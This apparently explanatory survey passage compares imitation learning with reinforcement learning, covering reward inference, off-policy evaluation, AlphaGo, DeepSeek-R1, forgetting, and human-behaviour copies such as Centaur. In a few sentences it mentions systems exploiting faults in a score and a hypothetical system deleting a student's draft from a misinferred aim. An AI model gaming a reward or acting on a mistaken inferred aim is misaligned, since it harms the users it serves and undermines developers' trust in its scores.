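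A system that infers a reward doesn't necessarily outperform the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method also matches average features. In the Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that this method is imitation, because it never outperforms the expert and copies every habit that the features can measure. In the route example, a system that samples from the formula takes the shorter route 80% of the time, as the drivers do, while a system that maximises the inferred reward always takes it. Only the second can do better than the drivers, but it can also do much worse if the inferred reward is wrong.

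### Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from errors

More routes helped in the taxi example because the formula already assumed how drivers turn their aims into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. Anyone observing the person sees only the policy:

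p(R) = π

Their argument gives the observer every advantage by assuming that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Any reward fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's actual policy.
2. Some of the fitting pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, the person's only aim at each moment is to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.
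3. Every sensible pair has an opposite. If a planner that pursues R explains the behaviour, so does a reversed planner that pursues −R. A careful driver might want to avoid crashes, or might want to crash and be perfectly bad at it.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Once the policy is known, a short program can produce the absurd pairs, and the reversed pair needs little more than two minus signs.
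5. A sensible pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what somebody will pay for chocolate and how strongly it affects what they will pay for wine.

The first three steps are straightforward mathematics. The fourth depends on a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring simplicity, and the fifth is a conjecture with supporting arguments. But the reversed pair alone shows that an observer cannot use simplicity to identify the right aim. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs.

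Asking the driver what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour. To use it, we have to assume, often reasonably, that he is sincere and knows his own aims.

### Replies to the argument

People infer each other's aims every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. The practical question is therefore whether a few plausible assumptions are enough to infer aims from behaviour.

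Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes the student prefers immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

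Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how a demonstrator plans, instead of choosing one bias in advance. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the developer knows its aims in some of the tasks. The demonstrators were 12 programs that moved around small grids. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in another way. Half of them also acted with random noise.

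The measure was how much reward a system would earn by pursuing the inferred aim, as a percentage of the maximum.

| How the method modelled the demonstrator | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known aims | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the aim, with no optimal starting point | 2.6% |

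The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The other two learned models beat both fixed assumptions, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known aims. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

Their detailed results support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner did better for all six noiseless demonstrators, but the network trained on known aims did better for five of the six noisy ones. Real people are noisy, which favours learning their biases. However, the demonstrators were all programs, and a person's biases probably vary more from task to task than theirs did.

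An observer who knows about a person's biases can even use them to infer the person's aims. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie near it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows which reward they value more.

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive conditions for how far behaviour can depart from a standard model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They also point out that the required accuracy depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants a better copy can use an inferred reward that isn't the person's true aim, as long as it improves the copy, but that reward won't do for a developer who wants to know what the person values.

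### Learning from old medical records

Measured results can mislead even when the score is correct and nobody games it. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients who received treatment A or treatment B. The doctors could see how ill each patient was, but the records contain only the treatment and whether the patient recovered. The full facts are:

| Patients | Recovered with A | Recovered with B |
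|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Severe cases | 34 of 65 | 2 of 5 |
| All cases | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

A system that learns from the recorded outcomes uses only the bottom row, so it chooses B. B looks better in that row only because the doctors gave it mostly to patients with mild illness. It did no better than A in mild cases and worse in severe ones.

Of 100 similar patients, 30 have mild illness and 70 have severe illness. If these recovery rates held for them too, giving everyone B would lead to about 28 recoveries in each group, or 56% overall. Giving everyone A would raise this to about 65%. The doctors' own decisions produced a 64% recovery rate, so an exact copy of the doctors would do better than the system trained on outcomes.

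A model trained on these records to copy the doctors could not match them exactly, because it would not have the severity either. If it gave A to a random 80% of patients, about 63% would recover. If it always chose the doctors' most common treatment, it would give everyone A, and 65% would recover. The 65% result is partly luck, because the doctors' most common choice is also the better treatment.

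The error arises because the system learned from treatments that other people chose. If it had chosen the treatments itself, without seeing severity, its choices could not have depended on severity, and B would not have received the easier cases. Like the bank's selective labels, the hospital's outcomes depend on a judgement that is not in the records.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

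*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. A common method gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often:

estimated result = (1 / n) × Σ [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × R

Here n is the number of records, π is the new policy, μ (mu) is the doctors' policy and R is the recorded result.

Suppose the hospital had recorded severity. The doctors gave B to half of the mild cases and to 5 of the 70 severe ones. To estimate the result of giving B to everyone, each mild patient who received B counts as two patients and each severe one as 14. Patients who received A have a weight of zero. The 14 mild and 2 severe recoveries then count as 28 + 28 = 56 recoveries, which gives the correct rate of 56%.

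Without the severity, the weights can be based only on the overall share of patients who received B, which is a fifth. Each patient who received B therefore counts as five, and the estimate is 16 × 5 / 100, or 80%. This repeats the original mistake, and more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The method also fails if the doctors never took an action that the new policy requires. If no severe case had received B, no weighting of the data could show how B works in severe cases. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* likewise states that a language model's new policy may only give answers that the old one could have given.

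Rare actions cause a milder version of this problem. If one more of the five severe cases had recovered with B, the estimate for B would have risen from 56% to 70%, and B would have looked better than A. The 20 patients who received B provide about as much information as 10 equally weighted patients would. The evaluator should therefore report the largest weights along with the estimate.

Long tasks make the weights much larger, because the ratios for successive decisions multiply. Suppose that at each decision the doctors chose a particular action half the time, and a new policy always chooses it. A record with 10 decisions then has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if every decision matches, and zero otherwise. On average, only one record in 1,024 would count. Wu and colleagues note that weights over a whole sequence can make training unstable, and that developers commonly weight each token separately.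 This is more stable but doesn't fully correct for how earlier actions changed the situation.

### What a trial adds

In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides whether each patient receives treatment A or B. Severe cases then divide about evenly between the two, even if nobody records severity or knows that it matters. The trial also gives results for combinations that doctors avoid, such as B in severe cases.

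Randomisation removes the systematic error but not the random error. If the recovery rates are 65% with A and 56% with B, a trial with 50 patients in each group would show more recoveries with B about one time in six. The hospital would need about 500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

In a trial of that size, giving half the patients B would lead to about 43 fewer recoveries than giving everyone A. A hospital can justify this only while it doesn't know which treatment is better, and it should check the results during the trial so it can stop early if the difference becomes clear.

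## Choosing between imitation and outcomes, and combining them

The hospital could count recoveries and, for a while, assign treatments at random. Many developers can't measure outcomes or assign actions at random, and some have such good demonstrators that they hardly need to. A developer can usually choose the method that suits a task by answering five questions.

| Question | Answer that favours imitation | Answer that favours outcomes |
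|---|---|---|
| Can the developer measure the result? | No, or only with a poor substitute | Yes, soon after the action |
| Can the system safely try and fail? | No | Yes, for example in a good simulator |
| How good and how varied are the demonstrators? | Skilled, and recorded in many situations | Weak, or all prone to the same error |
| How long is the horizon? | Short | Long, if success isn't too rare |
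| Must the behaviour stay human-like? | Yes | No |

A system can learn to write letters of condolence by imitating the many people who write them well, even though nobody can score such a letter the way a bank can score a loan.

A system that can't practise has to learn from the results of other people's choices, and those results have the same gaps that misled the hospital. Practising in a simulator avoids this problem if the simulated cyclists behave like real ones.

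A system that copies demonstrators can avoid their random mistakes, but it can detect a mistake they all share only by learning from outcomes. Varied demonstrations help later training on outcomes because they give the system more behaviours to try.

Imitation and learning from outcomes are both harder when a task takes many actions. A system trained by imitation has more time to drift away from the recorded situations, and one that learns from outcomes may take hundreds of actions before it receives a single score.

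If a system is meant to behave like people, that can outweigh the other considerations in choosing between imitation and learning from outcomes. For example, a chess partner for beginners should make beginners' mistakes, and the simulated drivers in a traffic test should be as impatient as real ones. Training on outcomes removes such behaviour wherever other behaviour scores better.

The best choice can differ between versions of the same game. In *Unveiling the Role of Expert Guidance*, Gomaa and Mahdy (2023) trained systems to shoot birds in a simple video game. In the easy version, reinforcement learning scored 0.98 out of 1 after 162,000 steps, while behaviour cloning scored 0.89 after more than 500,000.

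The harder version of the game had limited ammunition, a bonus bird and a bird that cost points. Cloning failed, scoring −0.77. Reinforcement learning scored 1.4 out of 2, but largely by firing at the places where birds usually appeared. The best result, 1.67, came from combining the game's score with a reward for behaving like the demonstrator, who had averaged 1.5. That system also learned to fire where birds usually appeared. This was a small workshop study with very few demonstrations, so the scores are only a rough guide.

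For many real tasks, the five answers conflict. A self-driving car's collisions are easy to count, but the car can't learn by colliding, and other road users need to be able to predict what it will do. Developers of such systems often combine imitation with learning from outcomes.

### Why imitation usually comes first

Suppose a task has ten stages, and a system acting at random gets through each with probability 0.4. It completes the whole task with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about once in 10,000 tries. If imitation raises the probability for each stage to 0.74, the system succeeds about once in 20 tries.

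| | Random start | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one try | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Average number of tries for 100 successes | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Time needed at one minute a try | 694 days | 33 hours |
| Chance of any success in eight tries | 0.08% | 34% |

The last row matters because a common training method for language models compares a group of answers to the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the weight of each answer as:

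weight = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

If one answer in eight is right and earns one point, its weight is about +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the system learns nothing from the scores. Imitation makes groups with both right and wrong answers common enough for training on outcomes to begin.

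Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) compared the methods directly in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*. Five people searched a virtual field for 325 coins, most of them in four clusters. Each person made ten recorded runs of eight minutes and collected 244 coins on average. The researchers trained a separate imitator on each of the 50 runs, then trained it further by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, with a reward of one point per coin.

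Before practising, none of the imitators matched the people. Reinforcement learning without imitation stayed far below them. Imitation followed by practice beat the average person in 39 of the 50 cases and the copied run in 31. The starting level explains only part of the gain, because the imitators also explored the field more like people and so found clusters sooner.

The combination still didn't match the best human runs. A tenth of the human runs collected more than 85% of the coins, which none of the trained systems did. Practice also stopped improving on imitation when the researchers removed the information about whether a coin was nearby and in which direction. A developer who sees no benefit from practice should check what the system can observe before assuming the reward is at fault.

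### Go, Minecraft and driving

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the best-known early example of this order. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games by strong players, and it predicted 57% of the players' moves (Silver, Huang et al., *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and won more than 80% of its games against the original network. The finished program combined such networks with a search through possible moves, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

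That program still used the imitator to suggest which moves to search. The imitator did this better than the improved network, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but was a weaker player.

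Go is nearly ideal for learning from outcomes, because the rules determine who won and losing a game harms nobody. Self-play also solves the problem of rare success, since a player wins about half its games against an opponent of equal strength. This solution isn't available for tasks that have no opponent, such as a robot folding a shirt.

In Minecraft, reinforcement learning needed imitation to get started. In OpenAI's Video PreTraining project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a model to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online video, then rewarded it for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players typically need more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to make one. A model that started reinforcement learning from random behaviour earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably, which is the first step. A model that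 started as an imitator with extra training on the early game learned to make the pickaxe, though in only 2.5% of ten-minute episodes.

In driving, imitation alone works well in ordinary traffic, and learning from outcomes helps mainly in rare, dangerous situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy to imitate more than 100,000 miles of city driving, and added simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In simulation, the combined method reduced failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%. Imitation alone performed well in easy situations, which the recordings covered well, so a test on average traffic would have missed most of the benefit.

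### The penalty for leaving the imitator

The penalty that developers use to limit gaming also keeps a practising system close to the behaviour it imitated. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual form for language models in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the policy it started from. Both averages are over the system's own answers. The second average is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

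Suppose success earns one point and failure earns none. By the same rule as for the scoring error, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of success by e^(1/β).

| Weight β | Best success rate, starting from 1 in 20 | Best success rate, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 69% |

A strong penalty keeps the system close to its demonstrators, including their failures. At a weight of 1, even a perfect training method would leave the imitator failing 87% of the time. With a weak penalty, the system can score almost perfectly, but it may stop behaving like a person, lose skills it had, or exploit faults in the score. The table also shows a second advantage of a good imitator. A policy that already succeeds fairly often can improve a great deal without moving far from its original behaviour.

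In theory, the penalty also preserves variety. Suppose passing a tree on the left scores the same as passing it on the right, and 70% of drivers went left. The best policy under the penalty still goes left in 70% of its successful passes. Without the penalty, any proportion scores the same, so chance events in training can push the policy towards one side.

The evidence from practice is mixed. In the Minecraft project, training without the penalty stalled after the first few items, probably because the system lost imitated skills before they could earn a reward. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, saw no such benefit when they added a penalty with a weight of 0.001 to a language model's training. Success on a single try was similar with and without the penalty, but the share of problems solved at least once in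 128 tries was much lower with it. They tried only this one weight, so another might work better. Developers still have to measure variety after training, because the penalty may not preserve it.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without copied examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested whether a language model needs worked solutions to copy before it can learn reasoning from scores. The first model in this test, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Simple rules scored each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or running the program it contained.

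R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its text as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. A rule that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution written half in English and half in Chinese. The company therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) sets out:

1. The model copies thousands of long worked solutions.
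2. Reinforcement learning improves its reasoning, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The developers collect 600,000 of the model's own correct solutions, add about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and train it to copy them all.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning makes it more helpful and less harmful while refining its reasoning.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used only rules for scoring in stage 2 and introduced a learned model of people's preferences in stage 4, once the model's reasoning was firmly established.

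R1-Zero is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that a system can learn without human examples, because its pretraining had already taught it to imitate an enormous amount of human text, including a lot of mathematics. Its training left out only the additional set of worked solutions.

More imitation before reinforcement learning isn't always better. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which it harmed the reinforcement learning that followed, and others in which an early version of the imitator was a better starting point than the finished one. One possible reason is that long imitation leaves the model with fewer approaches to try. The survey also reports that imitation followed by reinforcement learning did better than several newer methods once software bugs were corrected. The bugs had produced some of the newer methods' apparent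 gains.

### Does training on outcomes carry over better to new problems?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Many later papers took up the strong claim in its title. In the card game, a model might learn with jacks, queens and kings all counting as ten, and then be tested with them counting as 11, 12 and 13. Models trained by RL carried their gains over to the new rules and to changes in the pictures, while models trained by SFT struggled. But RL worked only after some SFT had made the format of the model's answers consistent.

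Later work suggests that the title is too sweeping. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind it were done under very different conditions. For example, the card-game study trained without long worked reasoning, and another study stopped imitation fairly early. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that, with suitable examples, ordinary imitation could generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better.

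Hou and colleagues looked at the amount of data. In comparisons, imitation typically uses one correct answer to each question, while reinforcement learning uses eight attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitators trained on about 15,000 answers, one for each question, did worse.

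The gap almost closed when the imitators trained on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. Adding 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of attempts, closed the rest of it. Many wrong answers contain several correct steps before the mistake, so copying them can still help. An imitator trained on a mixture of answers from two models did better than reinforcement learning.

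However, 90% of the answers in that best mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. The experiment shows that an imitator can copy what another system learned from outcomes, but it provides little evidence about whether human demonstrations would have worked as well. Some of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. One imitator scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get roughly 10%, so it probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

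### Does it add abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving each model many attempts at each problem and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

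Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of tries and problem B in 1%. Its average success on one try is 15.5%, but with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is about 96%. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its rate on B to zero. Average success on one try rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses didn't explain this, since the researchers found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems that a starting model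 had solved.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Copying a stronger model's worked solutions, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Cai and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis and offer a remedy. They first gave a model 256 tries at each training problem. They then selected 20 problems at the edge of its ability, half of them unsolved, and trained it on worked solutions prepared by a teacher model. After that, they trained it with reinforcement learning, and they repeated the cycle three times.

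Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Counted over all five models, the starting models had failed 538 problems. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had previously solved, leaving 350 failures.

This supports combining the methods more than it refutes Yue and colleagues, since the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, and the comparison included no model trained on those solutions alone. The results for ordinary reinforcement learning are a better counterexample. This training raised the pass@256 of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 23.3% to 36.7% on the 2024 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, but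 the 2025 gain of about seven problems is hard to dismiss. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liu and others in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

The claim that training "only brings out what is already there" therefore describes many training runs with small models, but it isn't a general rule. Whether training adds new abilities or brings out existing ones may not matter to a user who gets one answer, because a solution that appears once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can pick it out.

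### What the system forgets

New training can also damage old skills, so a driving system taught to handle snow might get worse at roundabouts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, trying dozens of settings for each. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a simulated robot on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while language models that learned the new tasks equally well by imitation lost a good deal of their old skill.

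Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and incorrectly the other 50%. The nearest policy that is always right uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its KL divergence from the original model is log 2, or 0.69. If all the demonstrations use style B, a model that imitates them perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

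Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with pictures of digits and clothes, and 71% in language models. They also worked out which correct labels would move the small network least by this measure. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so the choice of examples mattered more than the method.

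Two papers dispute parts of this account. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal workings but learns more slowly. However, it reports that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict how much a model forgets. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue that much of the forgetting blamed on imitation comes from overly aggressive training. When they made smaller adjustments in one test, each based on fewer examples, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on the old ones.

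*Retaining by Doing* (2025) had reported that gentler training could not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have got a different result because they also used fewer examples at a time, which allows many more small adjustments from the same data. They found that a method which trains on the model's own answers could also make the model forget badly with the wrong settings, although it was less sensitive to them. Testing old skills while choosing the settings takes little work compared with switching to reinforcement learning, so a developer should try that first.

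### Robots that practise after their demonstrations

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described π∗0.6, a system that starts from demonstrations and then improves through practice. Its training has four steps:

1. The robot's policy learns from people's demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task by itself, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People record whether each attempt succeeded.
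3. A second model learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. An action that brings success closer than expected counts as good, and the others count as poor.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with each action marked as good or poor. In use, the robot asks the policy for good actions.

The last step is still imitation in form, since the policy learns to predict recorded actions. The policy also trains on the failures, which a method that copies only successes would discard, so it learns what a poor action looks like. The corrections serve the same purpose as DAgger's labels.

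The company reported that this more than doubled the number completed per hour for some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These are the company's own measurements. The gains come from practice and human corrections together, so they don't show what practice alone would achieve.

### Does human data limit what systems can learn?

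David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a broad case for learning from outcomes in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that imitation can't produce discoveries people haven't made. They also argue that a system trained to reason like people would inherit their mistaken assumptions. For example, a system that learned from the thinkers of an earlier century might have explained the world with that century's physics. It could correct such mistakes only by acting in the world and observing the results.

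AlphaGo Zero supports their argument, as does their example, AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks every step.

Both examples come from fields where checks are exact and instant and failures are harmless, the conditions that most favour learning from outcomes. Silver and Sutton expect systems in other fields to use measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels as scores. The bank and hospital cases suggest that this will be slow, because repayment takes years to observe and each failed attempt loses somebody money or harms their health. A single number can also leave out much of what people care about.

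Human data also contributed more to these successes than the argument implies. AlphaProof began with human proofs, R1-Zero with human text and the Minecraft player with human video. When researchers left imitation out of the Minecraft and coin-collecting tasks, the systems made almost no progress through practice in the time available. The evidence better supports the claim that human data limits a system that only imitates. Even such a system can sometimes surpass its demonstrators by avoiding their random mistakes.

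The limit also doesn't count against imitation when the aim is to reproduce a person. A volunteer who records five years of her life to make a copy of herself wants the copy to act as she would, rather than discover a better way to live.

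## Testing whether a copy behaves like the people it was trained on

A developer can test a copy of a volunteer, or of drivers in general, by checking whether it correctly predicts single choices, such as whether a driver will wait for a particular cyclist. The developer can also check whether 1,000 runs of the copy contain the same mix of patient and impatient driving as 1,000 real drives. Finally, the developer can give the copy and some people a task that isn't in the recordings, such as driving through a roundabout, and compare what they do.

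A copy can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For example, a policy trained on a mix of patient and impatient drivers can match how often they wait on average without driving like any one of them.

### The noise ceiling

People don't always repeat their own choices, so even a very good copy will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the volunteer answers the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer 80% of the time. That 80% is the *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach given her inconsistency. If the copy matches her answers 68% of the time, it reaches 68 / 80, or 85%, of the ceiling.

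A score of 85% of the ceiling can overstate how closely the copy matches her. If each question has two possible answers, a coin toss matches her half the time, which is already 63% of the 80% ceiling. The copy matches her 68% of the time, so it has covered (68 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 60%, of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

How often a person repeats her own answers is only an estimate of how often a copy could match her. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and she gives her preferred one 89% of the time. She then repeats herself 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of the time, but a copy that always gives her preferred answer matches her 89% of the time. If she is instead perfectly consistent on 60% of the questions and answers the rest at random, she still repeats herself 80% of the time, but no copy can be expected to match her more often than that.

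In many experiments, researchers can't repeat the test on the same people, because someone who has learned which slot machine pays best will play differently the next time. They can instead use a model that predicts people's choices well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, uses a learning model fitted to people's choices as its human baseline. People are at least as predictable as such a model's accuracy indicates, but a better model may predict them more accurately.

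### Copies of 1,000 interviewed people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) made this kind of comparison well known. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then answered survey questions in the role of each person, with that person's interview in its prompt. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the copies matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while people who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own answers about 81% of the time. The copies' accuracy was therefore 85% of people's own consistency. Copies that received only basic facts, such as age and political views, reached 71% on this relative measure, so much of the score did not depend on the interview.

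Later results were weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built copies from people's earlier answers to hundreds of questions and tested them in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the copies' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only about 0.2.

A copy can have high accuracy and a low correlation. If 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, a copy that answers "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time but can't identify who would say "no". A developer who wants to copy an individual has to measure both accuracy and correlation.

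### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict how people in general behave across a wide range of tasks. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on Psych-101. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

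The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines. In others, they remembered letters, predicted the weather from cards or picked the odd one out of three objects.

Centaur's training is behaviour cloning with the log loss. The loss counts only the people's responses, so the model gets no credit for predicting the instructions. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original numbers fixed and added a small correction to each layer:

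output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is its fixed table of numbers, and α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are much smaller tables. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the additions increased its size by 0.15%. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. It went through the data only once because longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely.

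### What the held-out tests found

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models, each built for a particular kind of task. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better.

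| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, while 0.58 means about 56%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared.

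The comparison may put the cognitive models at somewhat of a disadvantage. Each used a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to a participant's style using the earlier part of the session. In the task with three slot machines, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-machine task, and its loss was only slightly better than the 1.10 that guessing gives.

Predicting the next choice from a real person's earlier ones is easier than producing a whole session, where the copy's errors can build up. Binz and colleagues therefore let Centaur continue from its own choices in three kinds of task. On a slot-machine task, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people.

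Another task tested whether Centaur's behaviour varies the way people's does. Players choose a spaceship, which takes them to a planet, where they look for treasure. Some players repeat choices that led to treasure, while others work out which spaceship leads to the better planet. Across its runs, Centaur used both strategies and mixtures of the two, in proportions similar to people's.

In the third task, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in four economic games. Centaur correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and the artificial player's moves 35% of the time, and human participants had shown the same pattern. The 64% figure comes from this one study, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments.

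Binz and colleagues point out several limits of Psych-101. Most of its experiments are about learning and decision-making, and most of its participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It leaves out experiments that can't be put into words, and it lacks information such as age and personality, which a model would need to capture differences between individuals.

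### What the critics found

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur tasks that expose human limits. In a memory test, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to a Science news story (2025) quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). The Science story also reported that Centaur had superhuman reaction times, as fast as 1 millisecond.

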